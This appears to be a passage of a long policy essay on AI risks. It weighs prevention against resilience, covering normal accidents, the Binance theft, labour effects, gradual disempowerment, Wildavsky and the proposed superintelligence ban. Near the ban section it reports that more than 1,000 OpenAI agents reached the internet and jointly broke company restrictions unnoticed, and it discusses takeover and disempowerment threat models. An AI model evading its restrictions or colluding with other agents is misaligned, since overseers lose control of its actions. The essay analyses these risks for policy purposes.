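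| Does the choice last without constant enforcement? | Partly, since laws and contracts persist but rulers can change them | No, each side has to keep checking the other |
| Is the danger gone once people have avoided it? | No, though it shrinks if power stays widely spread | No, as long as the rivalry continues |
| If it strikes, can people still respond and recover? | Usually from a partial seizure, probably not from a complete one | Probably from a gradual lead, perhaps not from a sudden one |

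Early rules could greatly reduce the danger of a coup, but they are unlikely to remove it permanently. Most other risks are easier to reduce when only a few actors make the decisions. To prevent a coup, though, those few would have to give up a chance at power, so they can't be the only ones who write and enforce the rules. Legislatures can impose conditions on AI companies, and so can armies, as customers. Employees can refuse to build a model with a secret loyalty, but only while the company still needs them to build it.

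## What can be done about harms that build up through everyday use of AI?

Some harms from AI result from many separate decisions. A hospital, a bank and a ministry may each hand work to AI for good reasons, but together produce a result none of them would have chosen.

Suppose 1,000 companies can each save $100 by automating a task, but each one that does so costs every other company 15 cents, perhaps by making a shared network less reliable. If they all automate, each saves $100 and loses about $150. A company that didn't automate would still lose the $150, so it has no reason to give up the $100. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call this harm latent while people are unaware of it, and a commons risk once they know about it and carry on. Early steering can do little here, because there is no single first step that a few people could decline to take, as a few scientists could decline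 to make the first mirror cell.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are interactively complex, so failures in different parts can combine in ways the designers never imagined. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble spreads fast, and operators can't isolate the failed part or keep the system running another way. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely ruins another.

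The Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania had both properties. In 1979 a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room made the operators think the valve had closed, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

Engineers can't test every combination of failures. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 groups of three. Adding an alarm creates another 100 pairs, so a safety device can contribute to an accident nobody foresaw.

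Perrow's critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credit constant training, backups and a culture in which junior staff can halt an operation. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons and found enough near misses to favour Perrow. Even if the critics are right, few companies run AI with the discipline of an aircraft carrier. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only one in five companies said they had a mature way of governing AI agents.

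In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies Perrow's theory to these agents. They act quickly, companies are connecting them to already complex systems, and they can respond unexpectedly to instructions that seemed clear. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents", most of them far smaller than a global catastrophe. He argues that countries that cope well with these accidents will gain an advantage over those that merely get advanced AI first.

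In Jackson's illustration, a country that gets the technology later has costs 5 per cent lower than the leader's. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the follower starts three years late:

| Leader's yearly costs | Leader's yearly net gain | Follower's yearly net gain | When the follower's total overtakes the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 71.5 | After 143 years |
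| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After almost 10 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | It is ahead from the start |

The advantage is large only if accidents use up most of the benefits. A company that expects few accidents has little selfish reason to prepare, even though its mistakes may hurt others. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, many of them at airlines and hospitals that had no part in the mistake.

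Jackson wants "firebreaks" that stop one company's failure from spreading. A company can limit how many actions an agent may take in an hour, give it as little access as possible, and keep a way to switch it off. Data centres need to be able to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off the others. Jackson thinks prevention is not enough on its own.

### The Binance theft

An AI tool can also give attackers another way into a system. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

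*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack that began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and within four minutes they had emptied five online wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP before moving on to other currencies.

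Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the new element, since none of the other steps needed a model. It isn't clear from the public account whether the theft would have failed without the tool. The attack was deliberate, so it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, but the same firebreaks would help. If the wallets had released at most a million XRP a minute, the thieves could have taken only 4 million in those four minutes. The limit would have had to be enforced outside the service they had hijacked, and it would sometimes have delayed honest customers.

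Binance's response was fairly successful. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, the company suspended withdrawals and promised to cover all losses. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. But money is unusually easy to replace, and a water company can't compensate for a week without water in the same way.

### Keeping the old skills alive

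In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky set out an agenda for critical infrastructure. They compare AI with the internet, which utilities began connecting to their systems in the 1990s and have struggled to secure ever since. AI helps run the power grid but also needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so a failure on either side can spread to the other. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to intervene. Pendleton and colleagues want protective measures adopted now, before they become too costly or impractical.

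This is a reason to steer early even when the goal is resilience. A manual control costs little to include while engineers are designing a pumping station, but far more to add once the whole network depends on AI. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) also call for limits on how much AI does alone, because it may handle familiar uncertainty well but perform poorly in a cascade of failures unlike anything in its training.

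But a manual control is useful only if somebody can still operate it. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics measured how often doctors found growths during colonoscopies done without AI. They found at least one in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced AI to help find them, and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so something else may have caused the drop, but the result suggests that skills can fade within months. A hospital that wants a fallback has to pay for regular practice without AI, and will be tempted to cut that expense.

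### What is happening to jobs and pay?

Some of the best evidence of lost jobs comes from American payroll records. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. The comparison accounted for company-wide troubles, but it could not rule out other causes specific to these occupations, such as higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom in software.

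Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. They ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. These results are compatible with losses among beginners, which an average over all workers can hide. The Danish data also stop in 2024, when AI agents could do far less than they can now.

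The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is even harder to interpret. In American business outside farming it was 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But it had been falling since about 2000, long before chatbots, and economists also cite trade, earlier automation and the growth of dominant companies as causes. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that workers are poorer. If output rises by 10 per cent and total pay by 4 per cent, a share of 60 per cent drops to under 57.

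Fewer jobs for beginners could cause harm years later. Each employer saves money by hiring only experienced staff, hoping that others will train beginners. If most employers do this, there will be too few experienced people in ten years.

### Steering towards AI that assists workers

The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose clean-energy model appeared earlier, proposes steering AI towards helping workers do more instead of replacing them. In 2020, he, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent but equipment and software at about 5 per cent. Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $110. With taxes of 25 and 5 per cent, the employer would pay $125 for the worker or $115.50 for the machine, and would choose the machine even though it uses more resources.

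They estimated that the best possible taxes would raise employment by about 4 per cent and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. This would help many people but not offset a large wave of automation. With other colleagues, Acemoglu has also proposed public funding for AI that gives less experienced workers access to expert knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that prices affect what people invent. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that higher wages for low-skilled workers led companies to patent more automation technology. But when the United States gave manufacturers a tax break on equipment, the factories that benefited most bought more machines and also hired more workers. Taxing equipment could therefore reduce employment in some industries.

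AI adds another problem, because the same model can assist workers or replace them. One company gave an AI assistant to about 5,000 customer-support agents in stages, which allowed researchers to isolate its effect. The agents resolved about 15 per cent more issues an hour, and the least experienced improved most. But an employer whose staff become 15 per cent more productive can serve the same customers with 13 per cent fewer people. A tax office can't tell from the software whether an employer will keep its staff or cut jobs. A subsidy for "assistive" AI would need constant policing, and even a good tax reform would have to stay in force, so both need more upkeep than early steering.

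### Insurance, retraining and cash

Researchers have tested adaptation more directly by studying an American programme that retrained workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. An early evaluation found that participants earned less after four years than similar people who had not taken part. Benjamin Hyman later compared applicants whose cases went by chance to lenient or strict officials, which removes most of the hidden differences between the two groups. He found that those who got the training earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly advantage had faded by the end.

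Training for a specific industry can do better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found that participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34 per cent. The programmes screened applicants and worked with employers who had vacancies, so the results may not apply to everyone who loses a job.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. An American version for people over 50 covered half the gap for two years, up to $10,000. Hyman and two colleagues found that people just old enough to qualify returned to work sooner than those slightly too young.

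Cash helps people who can't find another job, but recipients tend to work somewhat less. In a trial whose results were published in 2024, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a group that received $50 a month, and were about 2 percentage points less likely to be employed.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for steering, but it comes from economies where most people could find other work. Retraining would fail if AI learned the new jobs as quickly as people did, but redistribution could continue as long as the people who depended on it had enough political influence to keep it.

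### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people might lose that influence without any AI system rebelling. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them in line partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
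3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Companies and states that keep people in charge lose ground to competitors that don't.
5. Losses in one system spread to others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to change the law.
6. Eventually people can't command enough resources to protect themselves, and can't reverse the process.

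Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of power falls, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their own needs. Suppose people control 90 per cent of an economy and AI systems run the rest. The human part grows by 2 per cent a year and the AI-run part by 10 per cent. After 40 years people are more than twice as rich but control only 31 per cent of the economy. They might see little reason to object until the law or the price of land began to follow the interests of the AI-run part.

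The third step is the most open to doubt. Pensioners and children do little paid work, but many states look after them well, because pensioners vote and both groups have relatives who care about them. But everyone else in those states still has economic power, and there has not yet been a society in which nobody does. The nearest comparison is oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing many citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when the state becomes less dependent on its citizens.

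Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, so the society they describe moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to notice, disagree and organise, which could divert or reverse the process, and thinks that fear of advanced AI may disrupt society before the technology does. This is a good reason not to assume the outcome is inevitable. But resistance needs leverage. A strike, for example, works only while employers need the strikers. Opposition would therefore have to come early, when the harm is still small and easy to deny.

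Others stress that no central authority could make the decision. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity has no designed way to control its direction and has relied on having many parts that fail independently. If most institutions adopt a few similar AI systems, they may start to fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A country that hands many decisions to AI but can still take them back is not permanently disempowered.

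The five questions show why this is the hardest of the three cases:

| | AI in vital services | Jobs and income | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people know of the danger before they make the choice? | Yes in general, but not which failures will combine | Partly, since the size and timing are uncertain | Only in outline |
| Do few actors hold the choice? | No, though many users share a few suppliers | No, millions of employers do | No |
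| Does the choice last without constant enforcement? | Partly, since manual controls last but skills fade | No, taxes and subsidies need upkeep | Nobody has identified a choice that would |
| Is the danger gone once people have avoided it? | No | No | No, as long as replacing people pays |
| If it strikes, can people still respond and recover? | Usually, if the fallbacks work | Yes, while there is other work or enough redistribution | Perhaps only in the early stages |

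### What could give warning?

People can respond to a slow harm only if they notice it in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. It suggests forecasting from trends and following the same organisations for years, but says researchers first need to define more clearly what they are measuring. Kulveit and colleagues also want research to find the thresholds beyond which human influence collapses.

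*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for such harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, checking for signs that a user might end up with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgements or actions that were not really their own. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the potential for disempowerment increased over time. Users rated conversations with this potential more highly than others, so satisfaction surveys would miss the problem. The paper also warns against treating all deference to AI as harmful, since following good advice can leave a person better off.

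The same difficulty arises in institutions. If officials at a benefits office overrule its AI in only 1 per cent of cases, the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped checking. Managers can find out which by planting known errors. If officials catch 80 out of 100 one year and 40 the next, their oversight is weakening, even if the office is running smoothly.

The shutdown tests that help a hospital prepare for an AI emergency could also show whether people can still take decisions back from the AI. If the time staff need to restore a basic service grows from two hours one year to two days the next, they are becoming more dependent on the AI. The labour share of national income and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages could serve as national indicators, although both can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

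People also need to agree beforehand on how to respond to a warning. A government could require any office that misses more than half of its planted errors to return some cases to human staff until the results improve. Officials can commit to this more easily now than after they have dismissed the people who know how to do the work.

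## Is AI safety policy too focused on prevention?

Planted errors and shutdown tests are useful no matter which AI system fails or why. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies should rely mainly on general capacities like these, and several critics now make a similar argument about AI.

### Wildavsky's argument

In *Anticipation versus resilience*, Wildavsky used "anticipation" for attempts by a central authority to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, such as by banning the sale of certain drugs. A medical industry that can develop drugs for new diseases is an example of resilience. Wildavsky usually preferred resilience, because life is too uncertain for people to predict most of what will go wrong.

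A few days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) applied this to nuclear power in *Trial Without Error*. He argued that if people had demanded a guarantee of safety before trying anything new, they would never have had the steam engine or learned to make it safer. People can imagine endless dangers, and guarding against all of them uses up money they will need when something unexpected happens. Small firms that can't afford the precautions also lose ground to large organisations, which tend to respond to a surprise in the same way and so may all be wrong at once.

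Suppose a country faces 100 possible dangers, each with a 2 per cent chance of occurring. Preventing them would cost $10 million each, or $1 billion in total. The country could instead spend $300 million on emergency services that limit the damage from each danger to $200 million. It would then expect two of the dangers to occur and do $400 million of damage, so resilience would be cheaper, at $700 million in total. But if one of the 100 would do $50 billion of damage despite the emergency services, its expected damage is $1 billion, and it is well worth spending $10 million to prevent it.

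Wildavsky allowed for such cases. The 1979 letter recommends guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous possibilities and dealing with the rest as they occur. Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that anticipation is the better strategy only if people know what will happen, when, how to prevent it and how much to do, and then actually do it. If they had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of these five conditions, they would meet all five only 33 per cent of the time.

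These conditions are too strict for some dangers. The scientists who oppose mirror life don't know when anyone could build it, but they can still refuse to try.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy and to rely on resilience against catastrophes. They think drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because the real problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality. A strict licensing system, for example, might leave a few companies with most of the profits.

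In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) found much of this convincing. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, who had seemed vulnerable to automation. But Thompson also took seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, unlike cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

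Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. According to them, Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because it develops risky abilities that even its developers did not expect, and this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" on what companies may sell.

Wildavsky would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, since nobody can prevent a danger they haven't thought of. Thompson's position is still reasonable, because some precautions need little foresight. A pilot who hears a strange noise can refuse to take off without knowing which part is faulty, and a government can hold back a model until someone has tested it. But the testers may miss an ability they didn't think to look for, and a testing requirement does nothing about models that other countries release.

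### When is a restriction extraordinary?

Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by three marks:

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

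The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They place voluntary pre-release testing low on the scale and regard export controls on chips as modest. They object most to lasting limits on who can use capable models. They worry that each limit will lead to a stricter one as AI improves, and ask supporters of these limits to say in advance where they would stop.

They also think nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Even for nuclear weapons, which require scarce enriched uranium, nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no such physical bottleneck and, as Toner argued, any given capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. A single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the whole system, and the damage would be greater if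 governments had neglected their other defences.

This is a good argument against relying on nonproliferation alone. It is weaker against combining nonproliferation with resilience, since a hospital can improve its backups whether or not a model is publicly available. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting AI models, but they want other kinds of prevention at chokepoints, namely better screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials.

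### Do old technologies set a useful precedent?

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. The American government feared encryption would help criminals, so it restricted exports of the software, proposed that products include a secret way in for the police, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. People protested, and courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

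The comparison with encryption has limits, because encryption mostly protects its users, and hiding a message does not give a criminal a new way to kill thousands of people. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention that society accepted more government power when terrorists' use of dynamite led to wider surveillance by the FBI.

Their other precedent, which is closer to AI, is programs that find software flaws far faster than a person can. Anyone has been able to download these for years, and defenders benefited most because they had better access to their own systems. AI could have the same effect, but only if defenders fix the flaws it finds. Open-source maintainers have been slow to patch those that Anthropic reported, and in biology there is no patch to install.

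### Can governments build resilience?

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have a poor record on resilience. Resilience requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to pass warnings to thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses. They think the American government has become bad at such work after decades of adding procedures and letting more people block decisions. Restrictions are tempting because the president can impose some of them alone, on a handful of companies.

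They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. But that may not happen in time, and a flawed restriction could do more good than a resilience programme that may never get funding. Suppose a programme would halve the damage from AI-aided attacks but has a 30 per cent chance of going ahead. It would lower the expected damage by 15 per cent, so a restriction that is certain to take effect and prevents 20 per cent of the damage would do more good.

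In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and argued that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". They describe AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning a few companies' models would not be enough.

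The slowness of organisations counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal as well as for it. A hospital that takes five years to adopt AI may also take five years to replace its insecure software. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May that attackers do not face this delay. Resilience may therefore come too late, even if it is the right goal.

The time available depends partly on recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but in their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), however, cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The two findings are compatible, since AI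 may be much better at tasks with a clear measure of success than at deciding what to investigate.

The criticism that AI safety policy is too focused on prevention applies more to proposals than to enacted laws. Winter and Bullock (2026) observe in *Radical Optionality* that most significant AI safety legislation so far consists mainly of requirements to publish information or report it to a regulator. These rules can support either prevention or resilience, but they do fairly little of either by themselves.

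### Technologies that leave no room for error

Wildavsky's method of trial and error works only if somebody survives the error. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been white balls, which do good, or grey ones, which do some good and some harm. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

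Nuclear weapons happen to require materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagined that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. No hospital system could cope with their attacks, and cities would probably have to be abandoned.

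Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually reach a level at which devastation is almost certain unless the world changes in certain ways. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everybody condemns, and countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. Among billions of people, some will always want to cause destruction. Bostrom considered much stronger policing and global government as remedies, including a device everyone would wear so that the authorities could see and hear what they were doing.

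Bostrom left the hypothesis open, but thought nobody could be confident that it was false. The hypothesis is a strong objection to using resilience against every danger, though it isn't evidence that AI is a black ball. The remedy is also dangerous, because a government that watched everyone would be very hard to remove if it became a tyranny.

### The proposed ban

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think AI could be a technology of this kind. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying two kinds of AI. The first matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.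 People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The United States would seek agreements to ban superintelligence in other countries. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he looked forward to AI's medical benefits.

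The bill's sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites a case in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who said in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

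The best argument for a ban on advanced AI is that extinction is permanent, while a delay can usually be reversed. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, a ban that delayed it by ten years would lead to 6 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the ban would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If AI could prevent 10 per cent of deaths, the threshold would be about 0.7 points. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds.

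The calculation depends on the ban lowering the risk. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower it, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. They add that AI might prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary. He supports an AI agency but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

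The bill may also cover more than superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill would ban any system with one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say today's models can already automate research, so by their own description the ban would apply to existing systems. The wording is a serious problem, but Congress could fix it without giving up the aim. In November, Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress and hoped that some Republicans would support it.

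By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, the bill is clearly precautionary, but it meets the other two criteria less fully. A developer that loses control of its own system is directly responsible, unlike a company whose product a criminal misuses, and an act of Congress is part of normal government.

### Who pays for resilience?

Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience requires significant investment but is far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, though they don't estimate the cost of either. They are probably right if the alternative to resilience is policing every capable model indefinitely, but they may be wrong if the alternative is a short delay, such as the nine weeks before the public got a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

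Resilience is expensive because so many organizations need it. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, 13,000 school districts and 150,000 public water systems. If each spent an extra $100,000 a year on security, the annual total would be about $17 billion. Some of this spending would also protect them from ordinary criminals and storms, so the whole amount shouldn't count as a cost of AI.

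Resilience can be intrusive too. Tracking dangerous materials means checking who buys them, and a government may have to force hospitals to meet security standards. These measures interfere with fewer people than a ban on open-weight models would, but the people they affect are no more responsible for attacks than the AI companies are.

Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But the costs then fall on taxpayers, hospitals and schools, while the companies keep the profits from the models that made the spending necessary. If resilience fails, the victims are harmed as well. A patient whose operation is cancelled because of a cyberattack may get no compensation from the attacker or the developer. Wildavsky's letter made a related complaint about prevention, arguing that expensive alternatives to nuclear power would hurt the poor most, but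 poor towns are also the least able to afford backups.

Governments could shift some of the cost to developers. Bullock (2026) mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to make developers strictly liable for certain harms and require them to carry insurance. Developers would then have a reason to pay for defences or hold back a dangerous model. Liability would be less effective against an anonymous developer abroad, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions.

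The climate experiments found little sign that adaptation weakens public support for prevention, but companies have money at stake and may praise resilience in order to avoid restrictions.

### What both sides would accept

In November 2025, the magazine *Asterisk* published a joint statement by Kapoor, Narayanan and several researchers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The two groups still disagreed about how soon this might happen. Both expected AI to behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly all mental work as well as people, but they agreed that AI this capable would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research.

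Both groups supported transparency, independent audits and more government expertise. But in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both groups supported.

Winter and Bullock develop a similar programme in more detail. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but invest heavily in the ability to regulate well. Finding experts and setting up secure ways to test models takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger may not have time to prepare. Detailed rules written too early may also be wrong. For example, a 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

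Winter and Bullock would start by collecting information. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required each of about five companies to email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock would add audits and legal protection for employees who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken the law. They also favour rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs. For example, a law could require a company to pause if independent tests found that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

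Winter and Bullock would let governments devote an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital to this preparation. They think the stakes justify a measure even if it has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. But supporters of a ban could use the same reasoning, since a small chance of preventing extinction would also justify large sacrifices. Winter and Bullock reject a ban because they think it would hold back useful innovation and might not make anyone safer.

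Bullock accepts that a libertarian may see the plan as giving the government new powers and trusting it not to invent reasons to use them. Someone who expects disaster soon will think the plan does too little. The main difficulty is deciding when to use the powers, and a decision made after an irreversible harm comes too late. Conditions that trigger the powers automatically would help if they took effect early and outsiders measured them. Writing these conditions into law would also make them harder to abandon than a company's promise, such as the one Anthropic gave up.

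### Disagreements about facts and values

Some of the dispute would disappear if people knew more about how fast AI will improve, how quickly dangerous capabilities will spread, and whether society could recover from the harm they cause.

| Question | Answer that favours resilience | Answer that favours restriction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI improve? | Slowly enough for institutions to adapt | Too fast for them to keep up | Rapid progress on well-defined tasks, less on open-ended research |
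| How soon do dangerous capabilities spread? | Within months, whatever governments do | Slowly enough for controls to buy years | About half a year for hacking, uncertain for biology |
| Can society recover? | Yes, from nearly all failures | No, a single failure could be permanent | Usually yes for hacking, much less so for a severe pandemic, untested for an AI takeover |

Restrictions may not last if a capability spreads within months, and resilience may not help if the harm is permanent. When both conditions hold, the case for stopping anyone from developing the capability is strongest.

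Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. People differ over how much freedom they would give up to prevent a rare disaster, whether a company should bear costs because strangers might misuse its product, and how to weigh patients who need new medicines now against people not yet born. Two people could agree that a ban would delay a cancer drug by ten years and lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and still disagree about whether to support it.

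## How should effort be divided between prevention and resilience?

People with different values may never agree on how much to spend on avoiding disasters. But once they have a budget, fairly simple mathematics can help them divide it between making a disaster less likely and limiting the damage.

### Halving the chance of extinction

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues turn their three layers of defence into a formula for the chance that a particular risk causes human extinction:

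p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Work that lowers g or e counts as resilience in the wide sense.

Suppose c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1, so p is 0.01, or 1 per cent. Halving any one of them lowers p to 0.5 per cent. Subtracting the same amount from each has different effects, because lowering c by 0.1 halves p, but lowering g by 0.1 reduces it only to 0.8 per cent. The useful comparison is therefore how much effort it takes to halve each chance.

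Each halving usually costs more than the one before, because people start with the easiest measures. Suppose the first halving costs $1 billion for c, $3 billion for g and $5 billion for e, and each further halving of the same chance costs twice as much as the last. With $3 billion, the best plan is to halve c twice, which lowers p to 0.25 per cent. With $15 billion, halving c three times and g and e once each would lower p to about 0.03 per cent, compared with about 0.06 per cent from halving c four times. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend spreading a large budget across all three layers, but accept that a small one may run out before this becomes worthwhile.

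They make an exception when one layer can hardly be improved. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause global damage, so g, the chance that a disaster becomes global, is close to 1 and hard to reduce. They would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. If a hostile AI system had already spread around the world, e, the chance that a global disaster kills everyone, might be hard to reduce, since an intelligent adversary could search for survivors. The money should then go to prevention and early containment.

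The formula covers one risk at a time, so it can't show how to divide money between risks such as AI and pandemics. It also leaves out how one layer affects another. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that traffic restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment.

### Most disasters stop short of extinction

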